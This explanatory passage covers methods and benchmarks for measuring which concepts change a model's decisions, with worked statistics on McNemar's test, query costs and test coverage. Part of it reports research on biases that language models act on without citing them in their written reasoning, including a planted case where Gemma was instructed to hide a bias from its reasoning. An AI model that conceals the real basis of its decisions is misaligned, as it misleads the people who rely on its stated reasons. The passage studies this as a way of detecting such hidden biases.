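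A single edit can sometimes test a suspicion more directly. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, though the recolouring may have changed other things too.

### LIBERTy: texts with a known causal history

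To find out which method measures effects best, researchers need texts for which they know the right answer. CEBaB uses human edits for this purpose, but those edits contain errors of their own. LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, instead generates each text from a structural causal model, in five steps:

1. A set of equations gives each concept a value, based on its causes and random noise.
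2. The program picks a *persona*, which is a few facts about an invented author, and a *template*, which is an outline for the text.
3. GPT-4o writes a text from the concept values, the persona and the template.
4. The program changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.
5. The tested model reads both texts. The difference between its outputs is the reference effect, which the other methods then try to estimate.

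GPT-4o writes with *deterministic decoding*, always picking the most likely next word instead of choosing partly at random. Otherwise, two texts with almost the same instructions could turn out completely different. But deterministic decoding alone would produce generic, repetitive texts, so the personas and templates supply the variety.

One equation in the data on job applicants sets education, from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate):

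education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise, rounded to the nearest level

The program calculates education from number codes for race, age group and gender. For a white woman (race 2, gender 0) aged 33 to 44 (age group 1), with noise of 0.2, the result is 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If the program changes her gender to male (gender 1), the result becomes 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. GPT-4o then writes about a man with a master's degree. The reference is therefore a total effect, which includes the effect of gender through education.

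The benchmark has three datasets, each with seven or eight concepts besides the label the model has to predict.

| Dataset | Type of text | The tested model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post asking for medical advice | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
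| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues tested five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen2.5 on texts from the benchmark, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight methods: the five kinds of matching, edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro, LEACE, and ConceptSHAP, which uses a model's activations to divide the credit for its predictions among concepts. They didn't test steering or CausaLM.

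### Two ways to score a method

The first measure is the error distance. Each effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each possible answer. The researchers calculate the angle between the method's list and the reference list, the distance between them, and the difference in their overall size, then average the three numbers.

Suppose a change raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.4 and lowers that of "not recommended" by 0.4, but a method estimates changes of only 0.1 in the same directions. The first number is then 0 because the direction is correct. The other two are both 0.42, so the average is 0.28. An error of 0.28 can therefore mean that a method gets the direction right but estimates only a quarter of the effect's size.

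The second measure, *order-faithfulness*, is based on the order of effects, regardless of their size. It compares two changes to the same text, such as a different race and a different level of education, by which one raises the probability of a given answer more. The score is the share of these comparisons on which the method and the reference agree. A perfect method scores 1, and a coin toss would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

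| Method | Error (lower is better) | Ordering (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence-comparison network | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, general language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

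The erasure figures cover only the disease data and the three models trained on it, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. For the same models and data, Gemini's edits average 0.59 for error and 0.47 for ordering, only slightly better than erasure. The best matching method averages 0.29 for error and 0.79 for ordering.

The test may also have been unfair to erasure. According to the paper's technical notes, the researchers calculated each erasure from the activations in the model's last layer but applied it at the embedding layer, which normally comes first. If the notes are accurate, the low score may reflect this mismatch more than a weakness of LEACE.

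Gemini's ordering score is no better than chance, but ties may partly explain this. Llama's score on the disease data is only 0.10, far worse than chance. This is probably because many edits left the output unchanged, so the method gave the same effect to two changes that the reference ranked differently.

The best matching method finds similar texts using a network trained to predict an applicant's quality. This is surprising because such a network places applicants of similar quality close together. The nearest text with a different concept value could be one that gets the same prediction, which would hide the concept's effect. Judging by the scores, this wasn't a serious problem here. Toker and colleagues think that training on the task helps the network represent the similarities that matter.

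Matching's lead over edits also depends on the tested model. The matching network is a version of DeBERTa, and matching does best when the tested model is also DeBERTa, with an error of 0.16 against 0.50 for edits. For GPT-4o, the error is 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for edits. When GPT-4o judges CVs, edits have the lower error (0.43 against 0.50), though matching still ranks the effects slightly better.

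The researchers also used the methods to rank concepts by their average effect on each model. The best matching method was again the most accurate overall. In the three rankings they examined closely, it identified the top three concepts for DeBERTa on the disease data but missed one in each of the other two rankings. For GPT-4o on CVs, the three most important concepts were work experience, education and race. An auditor who looked only at the top three would have missed race with either method, because matching put age in its place and edits put socioeconomic status there.

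### What the reference effects show about the models

The reference effects also show how sensitive each model is to each concept, without using any of the competing methods. Toker and colleagues score sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three answers, so the highest possible score is 2. When GPT-4o judged CVs, it scored 0.21 for gender, 0.36 for age and 0.42 for race. The corresponding effects in the benchmark's own equations were 0.37, 0.91 and 0.64.

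The researchers suggest that developers trained GPT-4o to respond less to demographic features, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o was also only half as sensitive to education as the equations were (0.68 against 1.36). On workplace violence, it was more sensitive to race than any other tested model, and more sensitive than the equations (0.72 against 0.48). GPT-4o was also not trained on the benchmark's data, so there was no particular reason to expect it to match the equations.

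### Why edits won on CEBaB and lost on LIBERTy

On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues found that edits by a language model measured effects better than matching did. Toker and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, explain the reversal on LIBERTy by how each dataset gets its reference answers. In CEBaB, the reference is a person's edit, and a language model does well because it also makes small changes to the existing text. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from equations that Gemini isn't given. Gemini has to estimate how a change of gender affects education, whereas matching uses texts that the equations helped to produce.

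This explanation is plausible for the CVs, where many concepts affect others, but less so for the disease data. In that dataset, only sensitivity to light and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so changing any of the other five should leave the remaining symptoms unchanged. A careful editor can make such a change without knowing the equations. Yet edits did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the interviews and 0.52 on the CVs.

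The concept-based matching methods are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. They look for texts in which all other concepts stay the same, including those the equations would change, so they too ignore part of the mechanism. Yet they still beat the edits overall.

Another possible explanation is that matching benefits from the source of its texts. It searches 500 texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations and the same kinds of personas and templates as the reference texts. Gemini is given only the text it has to edit, and its edits may carry some of its own style. Three of the tested models were also trained on texts by GPT-4o, so Gemini's style may differ from their training data. Researchers could test this explanation by having GPT-4o make the edits, or by giving the matching methods texts from another source.

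The wording of the instructions to Gemini probably matters less. Toker and colleagues used the version that tells Gemini which concepts may change and which must not. They describe it as the best of the four they tried, but it ranks third in their results, with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.54 for the best. That difference is too small to explain the reversal.

### How far to trust the references

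LIBERTy uses synthetic texts and causal diagrams that the researchers specified. The violence diagram follows a study of nurses in Minnesota, but the researchers chose the numbers in the equations. These make education level rise with a code number for race, which won't happen in a real population. The tested model's responses to the texts are still real, and Toker and colleagues reply that they want to measure what affects the model, not what happens in the world.

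This is a good defence of using invented texts to compare methods. But the references are total effects, so their size depends on the equations as well as on the tested model. Different equations would change different concepts downstream, and could also change which method comes closest to the references.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the CVs. They also rated how plausibly the second text in a pair could come from the same person in a parallel world. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and CVs again scored lowest, at 4.1.

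These ratings leave room for unintended changes. In one pair of personal statements, the only listed concept that differs is the applicant's socioeconomic status, which rises from low to medium. But the second statement also mentions that she has led teams and increased client engagement, and the first doesn't. If a model prefers the second statement, her leadership may be the reason. The benchmark counts this as an effect of socioeconomic status because GPT-4o is part of the process that defines the right answer. An editor who changed only the applicant's background would get a worse score for not changing her leadership experience too.

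Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" instead of gold because the texts are synthetic. Methods score well on CEBaB if they edit as people do, and on LIBERTy if they reproduce what GPT-4o writes from a new set of facts. Neither benchmark shows which method would best measure a concept's effect on real résumés.

A tester with a large collection of real texts can use both methods. Errors are likely if the editor changes something besides the concept, or if the concept is correlated with features that the matching search ignores. If edits and matches give similar effects, the result is less likely to come from a mistake peculiar to one method. If they disagree, she can read the pairs with the largest differences. She should also check whether the edits held mediators such as education fixed while the matches let them vary, because the methods would then measure different effects.

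## How many model runs the tests need

A tester with a reliable editor still has to run the model on many inputs for every concept. The number of queries she needs is:

queries = concepts × inputs × versions × repeats × models

Testing 20 concepts on 500 résumés, with two versions of each résumé for each concept, one run per version and three models, takes 20 × 500 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 60,000 queries. Making and checking the edits adds to the cost. If an editor writes both versions, the test needs 20 × 500 × 2 = 20,000 edited résumés, however many models it covers, because the same résumés can be used for every model.

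She can save money by comparing each edited résumé with the original. This halves the number of edits. Each model also needs only 21 queries per résumé instead of 40, because one run on the original can be reused for all 20 concepts. But any traces the editor leaves then appear in only one of the two versions.

### When to run the same input again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can accept an application on one run and reject it on the next. If it accepts an application with probability p, two runs on the same text give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 9.5% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. So if the decisions differ in 10% of a tester's pairs of original and edited inputs, randomness may account for most of those differences. To check, she can run the model twice on each of a sample of unedited inputs and count how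 often the decision changes.

Randomness makes single examples unreliable. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, a janitor applies for a loan and reports an income of $156,564. When the application lists him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it and describes the income as suspicious. When it lists him as African American, the model approves it and describes the income as strong. This pair alone is not clear evidence that race changed the decision, because the researchers ran each version only once and a second run of either might have produced the opposite decision.

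The average effect is safer, since randomness changes decisions in both directions and largely cancels out over many pairs. For a fixed number of queries, a tester who wants only the average should use new inputs instead of repeats. Let B be the variance of the true individual effects, W the variance that randomness adds to one measured effect, and r the number of repeats. With N runs per version, she can test N/r inputs, and the variance of her average is:

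(B + W/r) ÷ (N/r) = (rB + W) ÷ N

This is smallest when r is 1. Repeats are worth running when she wants to know the effect for a particular applicant, when she has few inputs, or when edits cost much more than queries.

### McNemar's test

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 résumés, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's name. The model makes the same decision in 900 pairs. In 65 pairs it accepts only the woman, and in 35 it accepts only the man. The *net effect* of the woman's name is to raise the acceptance rate by (65 − 35) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

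McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether an imbalance like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 pairs with matching decisions, because they don't favour either name. If the name made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (65 − 35)² ÷ (65 + 35) = 9

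Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a value of 9 or more about 0.3% of the time, so the tester can conclude that the name has a net effect.

Opposite effects cancel out here too, so a net effect of 3 percentage points means the name affects at least 30 decisions in 1,000, and possibly many more.

### Calculating the number of pairs

Before she starts, the tester needs to know how many pairs will give her a good chance of detecting an effect. Statisticians call this chance the *power* of a test, and they often aim for 80%. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives the code for a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

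n = [z₁ × √d + z₂ × √(d − e²)]² ÷ e²

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that are discordant, and e is the net effect. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the net effect is 3 points, then:

n = [1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.0009)]² ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 870

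The 5% level is too lenient for a tester who examines many concepts. If she tests 100 concepts that have no effect, she should expect about five false alarms. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 100 tests then uses the 0.05% level, which raises z₁ to 3.48.

| Discordant pairs | Net effect | Pairs for one concept | Pairs per concept when testing 100 |
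|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 220 | 520 |
| 10% | 3 points | 870 | 2,070 |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 3,490 | 8,300 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 | 4,150 |

For the 3-point effect in the second row, 100 concepts need about 100 × 2,070 × 2 = 414,000 queries per model. The correction multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.4. Effect size matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of pairs. If randomness doubles the share of discordant pairs without changing the net effect, the tester needs twice as many pairs, as the last row shows.

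The formula applies to the standard version of the test. *Exact* versions calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the most common exact version has considerably less power, so it needs more pairs.

The tester has to guess d and e in advance, usually from a small trial, and a poor guess can lead to too few runs. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* used McNemar's test to plan a comparison of four models' diagnoses. In a trial on 30 patients, one model alone was right in seven cases and another alone was right in four, a net difference of 10 points. The researchers instead planned for a difference of 18 points and calculated that they needed 156 patients. The formula gives about 440 patients for a difference of 10 points, with the same correction for six comparisons.

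### An automated search in stages

Arcuschin and colleagues designed their automated search for biases to avoid running every concept on every input. It looks for concepts that change a model's decisions without the model citing them in its written reasoning. They applied it to seven models and three tasks: 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The search works as follows:

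1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person. For each concept it also writes instructions for adding it, removing it and recognising it in an answer.
2. A second language model edits every input in both directions, so that one version has more of the concept and the other has less.
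3. A third language model rates 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5, according to how well they isolate the concept. A concept stays only if at least 75% of its pairs get a 4 or 5.
4. The tested model answers a sample of the original inputs. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that concept.
5. The tested model reads both versions of 200 inputs. The search again drops any concept that the model cites too often, this time looking only at discordant pairs.
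6. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, determines whether each remaining concept has a significant effect, is not worth pursuing or needs more inputs. The search doubles the batch size at each new stage and usually takes four to six stages.

In the last step, checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they pass the usual threshold would raise the chance of a false alarm. The search therefore uses *O'Brien-Fleming* thresholds, which are extremely strict at first and relax as data accumulates, so only a very clear effect can stop it early. With 100 concepts, the threshold is about 3 in a trillion a quarter of the way through the inputs, less than one in a million halfway through, and 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, at the end.

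Under a second rule, once a concept has at least 25 discordant pairs, a simulation estimates its chance of reaching significance if the search continues. If that chance is below 1%, the search drops the concept.

### What the filters remove

The quality filter rejected 235 (42%) of the 556 concepts that remained after the program removed duplicates. In the hiring task, it rejected 65%. Many of these rejections were sensible because the edits changed more than the concept being tested. For example, to test school prestige, the editor replaced a person's college with either Harvard or a community college, but it also changed a bachelor's degree to an associate degree. To make a résumé shorter, it deleted achievements.

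But concepts that the filter rejects could still affect the models' decisions. For example, none of the edits to an applicant's age passed, because they also changed the length of the applicant's career. So we can't tell from this search whether the models discriminate by age through that kind of cue.

The check on stated reasons also removes concepts that the model cites in its answers, even when their effects are large. Living near the job raised one model's interview rate by 20 points, but the search dropped this concept because the model discussed location. In a follow-up test, English proficiency raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. Models cited English proficiency much less often in the loan task, so the search reported its effects of 2.1 to 4.8 points. A tester who wants to know everything that affects a decision should keep the concepts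 that the model cites.

This check can also make a model look less biased than it is. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three reported effects across all the tasks, but its answers often mentioned applicants' race and gender. Another language model labeled whether each answer cited a concept as a reason, and its labels matched those of two human readers on 84% of a sample. Most of its errors were labeling a concept as cited when the readers found no citation.

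### What the search cost

The search reported 52 effects. It took 3.9 million requests to language models and cost $5,043 at January 2026 prices, or about $97 per effect.

| Part of the search | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tested models on edited inputs | 2,289,956 | $3,512 |
| Writing the edits | 982,852 | $1,247 |
| Rating the edits | 55,600 | $111 |
| Checking reasons in answers to the original inputs | 449,400 | $108 |
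| Everything else | 122,939 | $66 |

After the quality filter, the three tasks had 90, 152 and 79 concepts. By the query formula, testing all of them on every input, with two versions and seven models, would have taken about 8.7 million queries. The search ran 2.3 million, or 26% of that.

Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the stopping rules saved about a third of the total cost, which would otherwise have been around $7,500. Much of the remaining reduction came from dropping concepts that the models cited. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring task, 62 of the 90 concepts had been dropped for this reason by the end of the first stage. A tester who also wants to measure the effects of cited concepts can't make this saving.

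The number of edit requests exactly equals the number of inputs times the number of concepts before the quality filter, so the researchers paid to edit every input for every concept. They then rated 100 pairs per concept and rejected 42% of the concepts. Writing only those 100 pairs first, and the rest only for concepts that passed, would have cut the editing cost by about a third, or roughly $430.

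The cost also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487 to run, while Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, cost $31. For a new task with 1,000 inputs and 100 concepts, the researchers estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model.

### How reliable the results are

The researchers planted biases in a model to check whether the search could find them. In 80 cases, they instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants because of a certain concept. Half of the instructions also required the model to hide this from its reasoning, and the other half required it to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the concept as one the model had cited.

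This is good evidence that the procedure works for strong effects. The hidden biases came from instructions to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so their effects were probably much larger than 3 points. The paper's power calculation is a better guide to small effects. With 1,600 pairs, 20% of them discordant, and a threshold of 0.1%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. The average effect the search reported was 3.4 points, so it probably missed many others of that size.

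Repeating the search gives some idea of how many runs are needed. The researchers ran the whole loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. The search found an effect of gender every time, effects of English proficiency and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. A single run that finds no effect of ethnicity is therefore weak evidence that there is none. No effect changed direction between runs.

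The researchers also rewrote the edits for nine hiring concepts three times and ran the same model without randomness. The measured effect of a concept typically varied by 0.64 points between sets of edits, which is small in absolute terms but large compared with some of the effects. For one gender concept, the three results were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Five of the nine concepts had not been among the significant findings, but their average effects were 1.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the other four. A concept without a significant result here clearly can still have an effect.

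The hiring task included six differently worded gender edits. Across five models, they produced 11 reported effects, all in favour of women, of 2.8 to 5.1 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the search dropped two of the six edits because the model cited gender. Whether the model "hides" its use of gender therefore depends partly on how the editor signals gender. Merging the six edits would have saved queries but concealed this dependence.

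The largest of the 11 effects, 5.1 points, was one that stopped the search early. Estimates from searches that stop early tend to be too high, because a lucky series of pairs helps trigger the stop.

The published 95% intervals, many of which include zero, make the effects look more doubtful than they are, because the researchers used a method that ignores the pairing and treats the applicants as two separate groups. For the effect of minority ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, they report 6.0 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 9.3. The result of McNemar's test implies that the two decisions differed in about 10% of those pairs, and a paired calculation then gives an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

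### Betting against chance

O'Brien-Fleming thresholds require the tester to decide in advance how many inputs she may use. *Testing by betting* lets her stop after any pair. She bets imaginary money on the direction of each discordant pair. If the concept has no net effect, the game is fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If she reaches $20, she can therefore reject the hypothesis of no net effect at the 5% level.

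Suppose she puts 50 cents on "the woman's name helps" and 50 cents on "the man's name helps", and stakes 30% of each pot on every discordant pair. Each pot grows by 30% when its bet wins and shrinks by 30% when it loses. If 10% of pairs are discordant, she can expect to stop after roughly this many pairs:

| True net effect | Pairs to reach $20 (one concept) | Pairs to reach $2,000 (100 concepts) |
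|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 810 | 1,810 |
| 6 points | 270 | 600 |

A fixed test planned for a 3-point effect uses 870 pairs, whatever the true effect is. If the effect is actually 6 points, betting lets the tester use about two-thirds fewer. If it is 3 points, she needs only slightly fewer on average, and with bad luck she can need well over 870. If the concept has no effect, she will probably never reach $20, so she still needs to set a maximum number of pairs.

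In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) use this approach to test whether an image classifier's outputs depend on concepts such as "tail" or "stick". They measure how much of each concept the model's internal representation contains, rather than editing the images. They then bet on whether the outputs fit these measured values better than plausible substitutes. One of their tests takes the other concepts into account. For example, a stick may predict the answer "dog" well but add nothing once the tester knows about the tail and paws.

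The researchers rank a concept as more important if it reaches the target sooner in their tests. This ranking requires no extra model runs, but they have not yet proved how quickly a concept should reach the target. Stopping early also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. A tester who wants an accurate figure, for example to compare two models, needs to continue the runs after showing that the effect exists.

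### Pooling results across inputs

Measuring the effect on one applicant takes many repeats. Suppose a tester runs each version of a résumé ten times, and the model selects the applicant for an interview in about half the runs. Chance alone gives the measured effect a typical error of about 22 percentage points.

She can reduce this error by using what she has learned from other résumés. Suppose that the average effect over all of them is +3 points and that true individual effects typically differ from this by about 10 points. One résumé has a measured effect of +40. Most of the gap between 40 and 3 is probably noise, so a pooled estimate moves the result towards the average:

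weight on the résumé's own result = 10² ÷ (10² + 22.4²) ≈ 1/6

pooled estimate = 3 + (40 − 3) × 1/6 ≈ 9 points

The typical error is now about 9 points. Without pooling, she would need 60 runs of each version to get an error that small. But if this applicant is an exception, with a true effect of 40 points, pooling hides it. She should rerun the inputs with the most extreme results before deciding those results are noise.

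Pooling results across models can help too. In a small follow-up, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluent Spanish to 200 résumés and tested four models, whose interview rates rose by 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 4.5 points. None of these effects survived the full search, but four similar results are much stronger evidence than one. But they aren't fully independent. If all four models read the same edited résumés, a mistake in the edits would have affected all of them.

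### Changing several concepts at once

A *factorial design* changes several concepts in the same input and uses every output to estimate every effect. The complete test of the small lending program did this, using the same 32 queries to estimate the effects of all five attributes. A tester can also run only some of the combinations, such as four of the eight possible with three concepts.

The next table uses the résumé model that gives 70 points to a man without a career gap and 54 to a woman with one. The third concept is a hobby, which has no effect on the score.

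| Name | Career gap | Hobby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's | No | Listed | 70 |
| Man's | Yes | Not listed | 60 |
| Woman's | No | Not listed | 68 |
| Woman's | Yes | Listed | 54 |

To estimate the effect of a woman's name, she subtracts the average of the first two scores from the average of the last two and gets 61 − 65 = −4. This is the correct average effect, since the name lowers the score by 2 points without a gap and by 6 with one. Each estimate uses all four scores, so random errors affect it less than they would affect a comparison of an original résumé with a single edited one. The advantage grows with the number of concepts. With eight well-chosen versions, she can test seven concepts as precisely as she could by running an original and seven separate edits four times each, which takes 32 queries.

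The hobby has no effect on the score, but these four versions make it seem to lower the score by 2 points, because those with the hobby average 62 and those without it average 64. The model penalises gaps more heavily under a woman's name, and the four versions can't separate that interaction from the effect of the hobby. Running the other four combinations would correct the error.

Factorial designs also make editing harder. An editor who changes the name, the work history and the tone of a résumé has more chances to make a mistake, and some combinations may describe unlikely people. Factorial designs are most useful for concepts that occupy separate parts of a text and probably don't interact.

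### Skipping runs that can't change the verdict

Some tests check only whether a model breaks a rule. For these tests, *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents a tool called LAZ that skips any model run whose output can no longer change the test's result.

One example is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The rule is that starting higher, which gives the program more time, should not reduce the number of landings. Each test plays ten games from the original height and ten from the greater height. Suppose that after 15 games the program has landed six times from the original height and twice from the greater one. Only three games from the greater height remain, so its total can't exceed five. The program has already broken the rule, so LAZ skips the last five games.

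On 32 rules for several kinds of model, LAZ found as many violations as the ordinary procedure. It skipped a median of 30% of the runs and carried out 33% more tests in the same time. It also learns which order of runs lets it most often skip those that take a lot of computation.

A tester can use the same idea to look for applicants whom a woman's name harms. She runs the man's version first and skips the woman's version if the model rejects the man. If the model accepts 30% of men, she avoids 35% of the queries. Skipping runs is better suited to finding violations than to measuring the effect of the name, because she never sees the applicants whom a woman's name helps and so can't calculate the net effect or use McNemar's test.

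### Predicting results instead of running the test

When each run is slow, a tester may prefer to predict most results. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) does this for self-driving software, where one simulated drive takes several minutes. Its method, CART, learns a causal model from earlier drives, uses that model to predict which new situations would be dangerous, and runs only those in the simulator.

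The model has to be causal because a tester chooses the conditions of a new drive. Suppose fast cars drift 10 cm from the centre of the lane on motorways and 40 cm on winding roads. If 90% of the fast drives in the records were on motorways and the rest were on winding roads, the average drift at high speed is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 cm. But if the tester sets a high speed on every drive, and half are on winding roads, the average will be 25 cm. CART corrects for this difference in road type before it predicts the effect of speed.

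Giamattei and colleagues report that CART exposed more safety violations than other recent search methods, and did so more efficiently. But it has a drawback for measuring effects, because it concentrates on situations that already look promising under its causal model. If the model has missed a cause, CART may never run the drives that would reveal it. A tester can guard against this by choosing some tests at random.

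### When the edits cost more than the queries

Editing text with a language model is cheap. In the automated search, writing a pair of versions cost about 0.13 cents and running a tested model cost about 0.15 cents. Testing 100 concepts on 2,070 inputs takes 207,000 edits. A language model could write them for less than $300, while crowdworkers would cost about $52,000 at the 25 cents they received for each restaurant review.

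Edited images are likely to fall between these extremes, depending on the editor and the size of the picture. If each edit costs 4 cents, the same 207,000 edits would cost about $8,300, while 414,000 queries at 0.15 cents each would cost about $620. The tester would therefore save much more by reducing the number of edits than by reducing the number of queries. She can make the edits in small batches, reject bad concepts early and reuse each edited image on every model.

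High editing costs also change the advice about repeats. If a pair costs E to edit and each query costs Q, the best number of repeats is:

r = √(W/B × E/2Q)

With W equal to B, this gives less than one for text, so the tester should run each version once. For images at 4 cents, it gives between three and four. The calculation applies only to models whose answers are partly random, such as those that discuss pictures. An ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time, so one run is enough.

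Small image benchmarks can still detect large effects. Ding and colleagues' benchmark has 300 pairs. If 10% of them are discordant, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of about 5 points for a single concept. Detecting a 3-point effect would take nearly three times as many edited images, which someone would have to check.

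## Which concepts and combinations the tests reach

A tester learns only about the features she edits and the inputs she edits them in, however many tests she runs. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant possibilities that a set of tests reaches. Suppose she puts men's and women's names on 500 engineering résumés, runs a hiring model on both versions of each, and finds no effect. The coverage of her tests can still fall short in four ways.

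| Coverage of | What her tests leave out |
|---|---|
| Concepts | The applicant's age, which she never changed |
| Values | Names from other languages, because she used only common English ones |
| Combinations | A woman's name with a career gap, because none of these résumés has a gap |
| Starting inputs | Résumés from nurses |

Her result is good evidence that common English names make little difference on résumés like these. It is not evidence about age, and it applies to nurses' résumés only if the model treats them the same way, which she hasn't checked.

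Missing values are easy to overlook, as when a tester compares only brown hair with white and misses the effect of grey.

### How much a passed set of tests can miss

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured the failures that remain after a model passes its tests. They asked vision-language models 1,500 questions about images, and changed the images and questions in ways that should not affect the right answer. Five kinds of change applied to the image, such as blur or brightness, and five to the question, such as typos. Each kind had four strengths, which gives 40 tests with a single change and 400 that combine an image change with a question change.

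Two Qwen models failed at least one of the 400 combinations on 26% to 29% of the questions for which they had passed all 40 single tests. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average would hide this problem. An affected question therefore failed on fewer than ten of its 400 combinations on average, and a tester who tried only a few combinations would probably have missed the failures.

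Running only the strongest version of each combination takes 25 tests, but 11% to 14% of the questions that passed these still failed other tests. A strong change doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, the typos at the highest strength may fall in different words from those at lower strengths.

Since one failure in 400 is enough to count a question as affected, occasional errors in running or grading the model could inflate the figures. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so most of the failures are probably real.

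### Where the list of concepts comes from

Experts can list the concepts that matter under the law or in their experience. These lists are short and relevant, but they leave out causes that nobody suspects.

A language model can read some inputs and propose concepts, as in OCCAM and the automated search for biases. This takes little work and produces longer lists. But a random sample of 30 inputs has only a 26% chance of including a feature that occurs in 1% of inputs. The language model may also propose only the causes that people usually write about.

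The tested model's own errors are a third source. A tester can collect inputs that the model gets wrong, group similar ones and look for what each group has in common. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires labelled examples of rare cases, which are often the hardest to collect. This method also misses causes that don't produce recorded errors. If a lender's past decisions were biased and the tester treats them as the right answers, a model that copies the bias won't be marked wrong for it.

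### GIFT: starting from changes that flip the answer

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, find candidate concepts by looking at what flips an image classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. Their method has four stages:

1. For each of many images, a program searches for a small, realistic change that flips the answer. It uses the classifier's internals, so this stage is not black-box.
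2. A vision-language model compares the two versions and describes the difference in words, such as "the red metal ball became brown".
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the answers before and after each change, and proposes general rules. The description of the ball fits a classifier that looks for red objects, red metal objects or brown objects, so one example isn't enough to choose between them.
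4. A program drops concepts whose presence has little correlation with the classifier's answers. An image editor then adds or removes each remaining concept, and the researchers calculate its causal concept effect.

The correlation filter reduces the number of edits needed, but it can drop a real cause if that concept raises the output for some images and lowers it for others.

The researchers first tried GIFT on 12 classifiers, each trained to detect something in computer-generated scenes, such as a cyan object. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. For the twelfth, which detected red metal objects, the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 42.9 and 11.6 percentage points. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect was 61.6 points. When the vision-language model described each image separately instead of describing the difference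 between images, GIFT found only four of the 12 rules.

A harder test used a classifier that looks at street scenes and decides whether a car can turn right. Its developers had trained it to answer "no" when there were vehicles on the left. GIFT listed dense traffic in general and dense traffic in the left lane as causes, with effects of 51 and 45 points. The effect of dense traffic in general may partly come from cars on the left, since dense traffic usually includes them. A tester could separate the two effects by adding cars only on the right.

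GPT-4 did not include the left-lane bias in the lists it wrote without seeing the flipped images. People who studied ordinary images and the classifier's answers didn't find it either, while 65% of those who saw the flipped pairs did. This is good evidence that flips can reveal causes that other sources miss, but it comes from a single planted bias. GIFT can also miss causes, because it is limited to what its image generator can change and its vision-language model can describe.

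### Concepts that matter more together

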